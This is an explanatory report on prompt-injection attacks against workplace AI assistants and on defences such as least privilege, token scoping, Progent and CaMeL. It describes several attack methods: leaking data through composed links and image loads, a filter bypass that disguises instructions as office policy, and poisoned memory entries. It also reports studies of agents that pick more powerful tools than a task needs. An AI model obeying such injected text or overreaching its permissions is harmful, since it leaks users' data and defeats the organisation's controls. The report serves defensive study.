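Links are easier to fix than documents. Software can put the text a link carries into the chat box and wait for the user to send it, so that one click no longer runs a stranger's prompt. Atlassian can't do the same for documents, because users want Rovo to read them, so the fix has to limit how data gets out. PromptArmor blames the tool Rovo uses to open web pages, which accepts addresses that the assistant has composed. A safer tool would open only addresses that the user typed or an administrator approved. Allowing addresses found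 in the document wouldn't be safe, because an attacker could prepare several and learn something from which one the assistant opens.

PromptArmor also reports that the attack worked after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The switch removed the search but left the tool that opens pages. The Hacker News notes that only PromptArmor has reported this, and that Atlassian's documentation doesn't explain whether the switch covers addresses the assistant composes. An administrator who wants to remove Willison's third condition therefore needs a list of the tools that can contact the outside world, because the names of the settings aren't a reliable guide.

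Both attacks on Copilot got past several safeguards. The EchoLeak email was worded like an ordinary request to the employee who received it, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed it. Copilot removed ordinary links from its answers, but not links written in a less common format. In SearchLeak, the safeguard that disabled images ran only after the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while Copilot was still writing.

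The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but the list included Microsoft services that fetch any address they receive. EchoLeak used Teams this way, and SearchLeak used Bing a year later. Varonis concludes that an assistant can leak data without its own internet access. The third condition therefore has to include everything the surrounding software does with an answer, such as loading a picture.

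PromptArmor calls its attack "zero-click". The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the file and make a request, although nobody has to approve the step that sends the data. Neither report on Rovo gives evidence that anyone had used the attacks against a real organisation, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against one.

### What correct permissions can limit

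In these four attacks, the assistant opened only what the victim could open. The Hacker News makes this point about Rovo, where the demonstrations added a way for permitted data to leave without bypassing the permissions. The attacks broke the boundary between the user and the assistant without breaking the boundaries between tenants or between roles.

Correct permissions still limit the loss, since a misled assistant with the recruiter's access can't send out the salary list. However, the 2,000 passages that the recruiter may read include other applicants' CVs. The recruiter needs those CVs, so an auditor would find no access to remove, but instructions in a stranger's CV could still lead the assistant to expose the others. Varonis advises companies to keep legal, personnel and finance files out of Rovo's reach altogether. This protects the files but makes the assistant useless for the recruiter's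 work.

Administrators who follow this advice have to check that it took effect. Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans. According to The Hacker News, blocking it for one Jira product leaves its chat and search available if it is still on for another Jira product on the same site.

### Who may write the stored instructions

A line in a CV affects the conversation in which the assistant reads it, but some text affects many conversations. The operator writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the application places before each user's request. Builders write similar instructions for their agents, and some assistants keep a long-term memory. Anyone who can change this text can influence later users' conversations without getting into their accounts.

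A case at the consulting firm McKinsey shows how such text can be exposed. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security startup aimed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, on 28 February 2026. Lilli's public technical documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which didn't require a login. One of these 22 saved users' searches and copied field names from the request straight into a database command, so the agent could add commands of its own. Within two hours, by CodeWall's account, the agent could read and write the entire production database.

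That database also held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall found 95 model configurations and doesn't report changing any. It argues, however, that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command. Lilli might then have given consultants subtly wrong financial advice, or put confidential details into text they would pass on to clients.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that a researcher reported a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. Its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention prompts, so the claim that an outsider could have rewritten them rests on CodeWall's account, and CodeWall sells this kind of testing. CodeWall also overstates one point when it writes that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, because a database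 can be set up to record every change to a table.

Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the flaws in Lilli "classic" application security failures that happened to reach an AI system. He saw the writable prompts as a further danger because an attacker could edit them to change the answers every employee gets.

Least privilege would have contained this part of the damage. An endpoint that saves searches does not need to change system prompts, and if its database account had lacked that permission, the database would have rejected the command despite the programming error. On the example platform, the service account that answers questions should be able to read system prompts but not write them. The platform can reserve write access for a separate release process in which a second administrator approves each change. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends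 version histories, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts, so that a company can detect and reverse unauthorised changes.

The right to edit an agent also needs to be separate from the right to use it. If the furniture maker's agent runs under a service account that can open the salary list, anyone who can rewrite the agent's instructions can have it fetch salaries. The company should therefore grant the right to edit the agent as cautiously as it grants access to the account.

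Memory is harder to protect because the assistant writes it, sometimes just after reading a stranger's text. A false entry saved from a CV could affect a conversation weeks later, even if nobody reopens the CV. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which agents were worse at resisting planted memories than direct injections because they treated memories as established fact.

Filters designed for prompt injection can miss poisoned memory entries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that an ordinary injection failed almost every time against most of the memory-keeping agents in its tests, although one agent obeyed it 92% of the time. The researchers also ran their own poisoned entries through two detectors. A model trained to find injections caught none. ChatGPT, asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the entries phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as descriptions.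 An entry such as "interview summaries also go to the agency's address" contains no command and reads like any other fact about how the office works.

A platform can record where each memory came from and require a fresh check before text from outsiders triggers a sensitive action. Shared memory needs stricter rules, because if an agent keeps one memory for a whole Slack channel, an entry saved from a guest's message could influence its answers to everyone there.

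### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

A defender can lower the chance that an attack succeeds by filtering the model's input for injected instructions or by training the model to ignore them. Researchers used to measure the benefit with a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker whose first attempt fails can reword it and try again.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. The attacker, a program or a person, tried a text, looked at the result, and used it to write the next version. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

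Four of the twelve defences were filters. Three let through over 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One successful text stated that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to catch this would also block many genuine office rules. The program attacking the filters could see their confidence scores for each decision, which a stranger filing a support ticket could not. But human contestants, who had only limited feedback, also beat every defence they tried. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unskilled attackers.

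Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection since then. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Two studies from autumn 2026 give reasons to be cautious about such results.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave attackers up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, against seven models. The original, fixed texts succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. Once attackers could revise them, the success rate rose to 31% against the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, and to between 65% and 95% against the other six.

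*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker built at Google DeepMind. Eight teams of two AI agents work on the same attack, share notes, and copy from the best attempts so far. Together they get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the target model makes a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user books a tutor and the injected text gets the model to record a blood pressure reading.

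The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The tests differ too much for comparisons between rows.

| Target | Fixed texts or weaker attackers | Attackers who adapt, or the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.5% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Kurakin and colleagues) | 0% to 3% in 150 tries | 13% in 150 tries, 34% in 320 |

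The last row compares attackers that all adapt and can't see the target's reasoning. Weaker models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, and another copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13%. In one comparison, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded, but one of them reached 8% once it could read the target's reasoning. A target's perfect score may mean only that the attacker was too weak or could see too little. The other targets in that study did worse, and the three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, resisted in only 1% of scenarios.

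Kurakin and colleagues made the test harder for the defender by injecting harmless requests, which look less suspicious than a request for a password. They also switched off the defences that Google places around its models. In a separate test with those defences on, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That test used a different attacker and different tasks, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the defences contributed.

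An outsider who files a ticket usually can't see the assistant's response, which makes it harder to adapt the text. But they may be able to refine it on a trial account of the same product and send the victim only the version that worked.

An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company may choose a model for its score in one setting but use it in another.

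Limits on authority don't depend on how an attack is worded. If the support engineer's assistant has no permission to write in tickets that customers can see, an attacker can't make it post there, however many times they try. The engineer then has to post each reply or read and approve it. Surapani and colleagues propose a narrower restriction: an assistant that has read untrusted text can't write anything until it gets fresh authorization. They would keep filters and training only as an additional layer, because even a perfect filter can only detect that a text contains instructions, not whether the person behind it has a right to the action.

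For theft and unwanted changes, the evidence favours limiting authority first (a later section covers designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions at all). These limits can't protect the answer itself, though. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers trying to change something in an application succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 8% of tasks, while those trying only to influence its answer succeeded in 41%. The applicant who hides a line asking for a better score is trying to influence the answer. The recruiter has asked the assistant to score CVs, so it needs no further permission to give this one top marks. Against this attack, the furniture maker has to rely on the model's training and on a recruiter who reads the CVs before inviting anyone.

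## How can an assistant's permissions be cut down to the task?

Limiting an assistant's authority helps only if somebody works out what the assistant needs. Permission systems usually grant permissions to a whole account, but a single request requires far fewer. The furniture maker's finance director is allowed to pay any supplier any amount, but today wants the assistant to pay one bill, invoice 318 from a timber merchant for £4,200, which the workshop manager has approved.

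### One invoice at five levels

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels. In the invoice example, the assistant also has a second agent, called a *sub-agent*, check that the timber arrived.

| Level | What the platform decides | Limit for invoice 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model can see | One to read invoices and one to pay them, but none to send email or edit supplier records |
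| Timing | Whether the current step needs the tool | Payment only after the accounts system confirms the approval, and only once |
| Arguments | Which values the call may contain | Invoice 318, £4,200, and the bank account in the supplier's record |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | The amount, due date and approval, without the bank balance or other invoices |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Read access to one delivery note, and no access to payments |

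Suppose the invoice contains a hidden line with a thief's bank account number. The first two levels let the payment through, because the task needs the payment tool and the manager has approved the invoice. The third blocks it, because the account number has to match the supplier's record. If the hidden line is instead an instruction to put other suppliers' prices in the payment reference, the model can't include them, because the fourth level kept those prices from it.

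The fifth level matters when an agent delegates work without passing on a limit. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential.

Many developers stop at the first level, restricting which tools an assistant has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits popular kits for building agents and describes this as a common default. Under that default, the kit doesn't authorize each call, so an assistant with a payment tool can pay anyone.

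Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, combine the first two levels. Their method hides a high-risk tool until the task can't proceed without it and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. In their tests, injected text couldn't trigger the hidden tools, and agents still completed the tasks that needed them. The protection failed when injected text could forge the confirmation. For invoice 318, the approval therefore has to come from the accounts system, because anyone can write "approved" in an email. The method also doesn't check the arguments passed to the payment tool once it is visible.

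For the fifth level, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes that the platform set a ceiling on authority for the whole task before a coding agent reads any files or tool results. When the agent delegates work, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get. Untrusted text may have misled the agent by then, so the sub-agent's authority must stay within the ceiling.

### What a connector's scopes can express

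The payment service belongs to another company, which sees only the credential sent with the call. Most connectors use OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access an account. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not its values. If the same scope permits both, the payment service can't tell a transfer to the timber merchant from one to a thief.

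*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one GitHub project. If the user connects it with an older type of token and the usual scope, it gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every project the user can open. A newer type of token can limit it to reading one project, but the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

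Scopes can be just as coarse for data. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined apps from Google's marketplace and concluded that Google's scopes force the apps to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. A platform can also remove fields before they reach the model, but by then the data has left Google.

*Beyond OAuth* proposes deriving a permission, including the specific values it allows, from the request. Its system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to injected text meant to redirect them. Surapani and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach: a request can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt can include more than the user intended.

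### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

*OAuth token exchange* lets a service swap a user's token for one that suits the next step. For invoice 318, it could work like this:

1. The director signs in, and the platform receives a token for the director's session.
2. The platform sends this token to an authorization server and asks for one that works only at the payment service, only for creating payments, and only for five minutes.
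3. The server checks that the director may make payments and that the platform may act for the director. It then issues the new token, which can name both the director and the assistant.
4. The payment tool presents the new token, and the payment service checks it.

Someone who steals the new token can't use it to open the director's email, and it stops working after five minutes. However, the exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token, because the server follows its own rules and can return a broad one if those rules are loose. Surapani and colleagues mention another OAuth extension that adds the details of a single transaction, so the token could also specify the payee and the £4,200. They see the main problem now as turning "pay the approved invoice" into those details, rather than the format.

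The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Atlassian's connector uses, recommends that an application start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Servers also have to recognise that a broad scope includes the narrower ones, so that they don't ask for permission the application already has. Since 2025 the protocol has required that a token be issued for the server that receives it, and it forbids that server to pass the token on to another service. Without this rule, a connector could become a confused deputy by using a token somewhere the token's owner never intended.

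### The theft of Drift's tokens

The 2025 case of Drift, a chat agent for company websites, shows the risk of one vendor holding broad tokens for many customers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, let customers connect the agent to Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and support records. Salesloft stored the tokens for these connections.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used them to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attacker didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software or need any employee's password or second factor. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

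The customers were separate tenants at Salesforce, but a single vendor held access tokens for all of them. A token that could only add new sales contacts could not have been used to export support cases. Short token lifetimes alone would have helped less, because an application that works in the background usually also holds a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens, which a thief can also take. Restricting tokens to known network addresses is a better defence against theft. Okta, a customer that had done this, reported that the attacker's attempts to use its token failed.

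### How Progent checks a tool call

A platform can't add detail to another company's scopes, but it can check each call before sending it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that does this with *symbolic rules*, conditions that ordinary code can evaluate without asking a model. For invoice 318, a policy could be:

```
allow read_invoice  when number == 318
allow pay_invoice   when number == 318 and amount == 4200
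block everything else
```

If the assistant tries to send an email, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it. Progent also returns the reason to the assistant, so that the assistant can continue with the rest of the task.

Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request. Progent has a language model write the first one from the user's request and the list of tools, before any outside text arrives. The model then proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. But one of the recent emails contains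 an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a model that follows it might propose permission to send email.

Progent therefore compares every new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows and P′ is the proposed replacement, the rule is:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)   →  apply the change automatically
otherwise      →  ask for approval
```

A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold together, checks whether the proposed permissions, P′, allow any call that the current permissions, P, don't. Limiting Slack posts to one name allows no new calls, so the change takes effect at once. Adding permission to send email does allow new calls, so it has to wait for approval. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, whatever the model proposes.

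Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it.

These low rates must come mainly from the model's skill at writing tight policies rather than from the solver's guarantee, because the tests approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

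*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the policy writer to relax the rules. The solver turns such a change into a request for approval, so users who approve without looking are still at risk. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on such users and report that Progent still substantially reduced its success. But their main results come from standard benchmark attacks, and adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that looked nearly perfect against such benchmarks. Progent also can't help when the harm is in the agent's answer, or when an attacker only persuades the agent to prefer one permitted option over another.

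### Three other ways to write the policy

Other systems get the policy from a different source. MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), derives it from the scopes a service already offers. *AC4A* (2026) presents a system that enforces rules a person has written. *SkillScope*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), deals with *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people publish for others' agents to use.

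| System | Who writes the policy | What the policy restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, from the user's request, plus any fixed rules an administrator adds | Tools and their arguments |
| MiniScope | Software, from the service's scopes and how they contain each other | The scopes available for a task |
| AC4A | A person | Resources, such as a calendar, whether the agent uses a programming interface or a browser |
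| SkillScope | A model, after trial runs of the skill | Steps in the skill that the user's request doesn't call for |

MiniScope assigns each permission scope a weight, then looks for the set with the lowest total weight that covers a task's tool calls. This avoids asking a model what is safe, but there isn't always one smallest set. To find an invoice's due date, an assistant could read one email folder in full or the subject lines of every folder. Neither permission contains the other, so the chosen weights determine which private data the assistant sees. *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their lowest-weight set is unique. Their headline results concern speed, with MiniScope slowing agents by 1% to 6% on synthetic tasks modelled on ten popular applications.

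AC4A attaches permissions to resources because an agent can often reach the same resource in several ways. A rule about October's calendar, for example, applies whether the agent calls a calendar tool or clicks through the website. Case studies on Outlook Calendar and the travel site Expedia show that agents can work within restricted permissions and that the system blocks actions outside them. The case studies establish feasibility but don't give an attack success rate to compare with Progent's. AC4A also leaves open who should decide on the rules, and a small company may have nobody to write them.

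SkillScope addresses a different risk, that a skill does more than the user's request calls for. One published skill was described as recording a user's working sessions and charting them, but its instructions also had the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's machine and command history. To find such steps, Wu and colleagues map everything a skill can do and generate requests that would trigger each part. They then run the skill with and without a suspicious step. SkillScope classifies the step as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or the task succeeds without it.

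On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that overreached and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. It then confirmed over-privileged steps in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10%, and a manual check of a sample upheld about 94% of these findings. SkillScope repairs a skill by rewriting it so that an over-privileged step runs only if the user's request calls for it. This cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every task in the test.

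That repair is weaker than a Progent rule because much of it consists of instructions that the agent's own model has to interpret. Wu and colleagues chose instructions because people word the same request in many ways, and a fixed condition in code would miss those variations. But a model can misread an instruction, and about one in nine of the unwanted actions still happened. This figure counts unneeded actions under ordinary requests, whereas Progent's tests count successful attacks.

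### Agents that choose a stronger tool than they need

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use more power than its task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time in a test with 544 scenarios. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite this figure, but its meaning depends on how the test was set up.

Each scenario offers six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, and any of them can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database, which skips every check. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call works. Yang and colleagues count a scenario against the agent if it uses a powerful tool before it has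 tried all the ordinary ones.

Most of this behaviour follows those errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The 30% therefore describes agents whose tools are failing, and the behaviour would be much less common in an office where the tools work.

General safety training did little to help. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. Both became far more likely to refuse, but one model's overuse of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Recognising a harmful request seems to be a different skill from choosing a tool no more powerful than a harmless task needs.

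An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped more, but its effect weakened as failures accumulated. Training models to avoid the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, used more powerful tools than necessary in 64.9% of scenarios. Afterward it did so in 27%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

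### Showing the agent what privilege costs

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suspect that agents choose badly partly because they can't see how much power each option involves. Under their proposal, *elastic least privilege*, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and gets more by drawing on a budget that refills over time. The agent's planner, which chooses its actions, can see beforehand how much of the budget each option would use. Extra permissions expire automatically, and the planner can return them early to use less of the budget. The owner sets a limit on what the agent can ever acquire.

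The price depends on how much an operation can change and on what else the agent has. Reading costs 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Parkinson and colleagues also forbid one combination outright: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something outside. This closely resembles Willison's three conditions. The nearer an agent is to the full combination, the more it pays:

```
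price per minute = total power held × 1 / (1 − share of the combination present)

one of the three present:    multiply by 1.5
two of the three present:    multiply by 3
all three:                   refuse, whatever the budget
```

In a simulated example, a coding agent that has read untrusted public comments has to fix a failing build. Reading the public code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public project adds a channel to the outside, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. A small addition for repeated requests raises this to 14. The agent reads for six minutes, holds both permissions for another six while it writes, and then returns them, using 93 units in total. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

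In a second scenario, a public comment contains instructions for the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private projects before too little of its budget of 600 remains for a ninth. The system blocks its attempt to publish, even after the read access has expired, because it keeps a record of what the agent has had access to during the session. The ban on combining private read access with publishing prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

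The ban would also stop the recruiter's assistant from doing its ordinary job, which involves the whole forbidden combination, so the owner would have to grant an exception for every interview. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a programmer who wants to move private code into a public project. Their guarantees also hold only if every credential the agent can reach goes through the system, so a single old token left in a tool would break them.

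### Do agents respond to the price?

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but did not enforce the labels. In some runs, they also instructed the models to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools. In control runs, they showed each tool's response time instead of the labels.

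The labels worked by the original measure. With them, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, turned to a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. Labels with response times didn't reduce the rate for any model. But most models mainly delayed using the powerful tool. They tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, and then used the powerful one, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

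A stricter measure is the share of scenarios that an agent completed without using a powerful tool at all:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
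| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores low because it usually tried the three ordinary tools once, stopped, and reported the errors. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The Qwen and DeepSeek models mostly kept trying until something worked.

The instruction helped most models more than the labels did, probably because it told them to retry. Combining the two worked best for four of the six models in the table, but Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios. The labels are easy to add and worth including if they come from a source that an attacker can't edit, but they can't replace a check that blocks the call. The experiment doesn't settle whether elastic least privilege works as a whole, because it had no budget, expiry or refusals. Newer models have also overtaken the ones Parkinson and colleagues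 used, and may retry more sensibly.

### When nobody knows what the task needs

Permissions are easy to limit for invoice 318 because the request determines nearly all of them in advance. When the request is "Carry out the tasks in Alice's email", the agent learns most of what it needs only by reading the email, and an attacker's text arrives in the same way as Alice's.

Progent can handle such a request in three ways. It can refuse every expansion, which is the most secure option that doesn't involve a person, but then Alice's Slack summary never gets written. It can approve every expansion, which gets the work done but lets a few more attacks succeed. Or it can leave the decision to a person. Under none of these options can software distinguish Alice's request from a stranger's with certainty.

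A company can at least limit an assistant's permissions during the first, uncertain part of a task. Microsoft recommended in July 2026 that agents use separate roles for gathering evidence and for making changes, and get higher privileges only for as long as the work requires. The assistant could read Alice's email and draft a plan with read access alone, and the user would then approve the few changes in the plan. This limits what a misled assistant can alter, although it can still read too much while it plans.

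Exceptions to permission limits tend to stay in place when they have no expiry date. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access for a simple job. When the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, the team grants broader access and never reviews it.

### Approval fatigue

Every system in this section eventually asks a person for permission. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. That rate might be about right if nearly all the requests were reasonable, but someone who has just approved fifty reasonable requests is likely to approve the next one without reading it. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests also lead people to choose "remember my approval", which turns a narrow permission into a standing one.

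One remedy is to ask for approval less often. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. In the simulated attack on private code, the elastic system combined requests for 22 more projects into one question. The owner would have seen that an agent summarising comments was requesting access to 22 private projects, which is much harder to approve carelessly than 22 separate requests.

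A request with only the question "Allow the payment tool?" gives the director no details of the payment to judge. Surapani and colleagues want the request to include the operation, its values, the sources that influenced it, and options to narrow or edit it. For invoice 318, the director would see the £4,200 amount, the merchant's account on file and the manager's approval. The platform should take these facts from its own records, since a misled assistant may describe a theft as a routine payment.

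### Permissions that are dangerous together

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what they allow in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and source code. Each connection looks low-risk, but the agent can combine data from all four and act on it, even though nobody approved that combined access.

Sometimes the harm comes only from what the agent can infer. Suppose the assistant may read the director's calendar and the company's travel bookings. The calendar shows three meetings with an employment lawyer, and the bookings show a trip to the Leeds workshop after each one. An answer that combines them could reveal planned redundancies, although no document mentions any. Limiting the assistant to documents that everyone in a channel may read doesn't help if everyone there may read both sources. Surapani and colleagues include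 limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

The permissions can also belong to different agents. Suppose one of the furniture maker's agents can read the salary list and write reports to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and email a newsletter to customers. Together they could leak salary data to customers, but someone reviewing either agent alone would find nothing wrong, because the first can't send anything out and the second can't open the salary list.

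*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such paths before anything goes wrong. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write somewhere the second can read. If two agents can message each other, he assumes each can influence the other, since even a reply can contain an injected instruction. He then treats each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

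In a large company this would connect almost everything, so Parisel keeps only the arrows that span more than a distance the company chooses. He measures distance on a tree of the company's resources, with the whole company at the top, departments below it, and so on. Two resources that have only the company in common are 1/2 apart, and two in the same department are 1/8 apart. Sensitive data can at most double a distance, so a sensitive pair within one department is at most 1/4 apart, still closer than any pair in different departments.

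Parisel supports the theory with a worked example but no test on a real company. His method also finds paths that data could take, even if it never does, so a low threshold could give reviewers too many false alarms. For the furniture maker, though, one arrow is enough to find the problem, and a simple fix is to save the first agent's reports in a folder that the newsletter agent can't open.

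## Can an assistant be divided so that untrusted text cannot command its tools?

Narrow permissions limit what a misled assistant can do, but the same model still reads untrusted text and chooses actions. Privilege separation assigns reading and choosing to different components, much as OpenSSH separates the process that handles network traffic from the one that holds its secret keys. A hidden instruction may still mislead the component that reads the text, but that component has no tools.

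### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models and a controller. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and chooses the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A *quarantined* model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

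Suppose the furniture maker's recruiter asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `VAR2` to the recruiter.

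The privileged model has seen only two names, not the text they stand for. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only produce a bad summary. Willison allows one exception, in which the controller may pass an answer to the privileged model if it comes from a fixed list of words, such as "application" or "complaint". A word from the list can't contain a new instruction.

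Text in the email can't determine which tools the assistant uses, but it can still change the data those tools receive. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to send a shortlist of candidates to the contact at the outside agency, using the address in the contact's last email. The privileged model correctly plans to send one email with one attachment. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and a hidden line in the contact's email can make it return a thief's address instead, so the controller sends the shortlist to the thief.

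Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025, and Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he hadn't known of it. He had already called his own solution "pretty bad" in 2023 because it is complicated to build and one programming mistake can let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

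DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and also tracks where every value came from. It would handle the shortlist in four steps.

1. The privileged model turns the recruiter's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the language Python. It does this before the assistant opens any email, so an email can't add a tool call to the program.

```
shortlist = get_file("shortlist")
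email     = get_last_email("recruitment agency")
address   = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact's address", email)
send_email(recipient = address, attachment = shortlist)
```

2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, calls the tools one at a time. It attaches tags to each result that record its source and who may read it.
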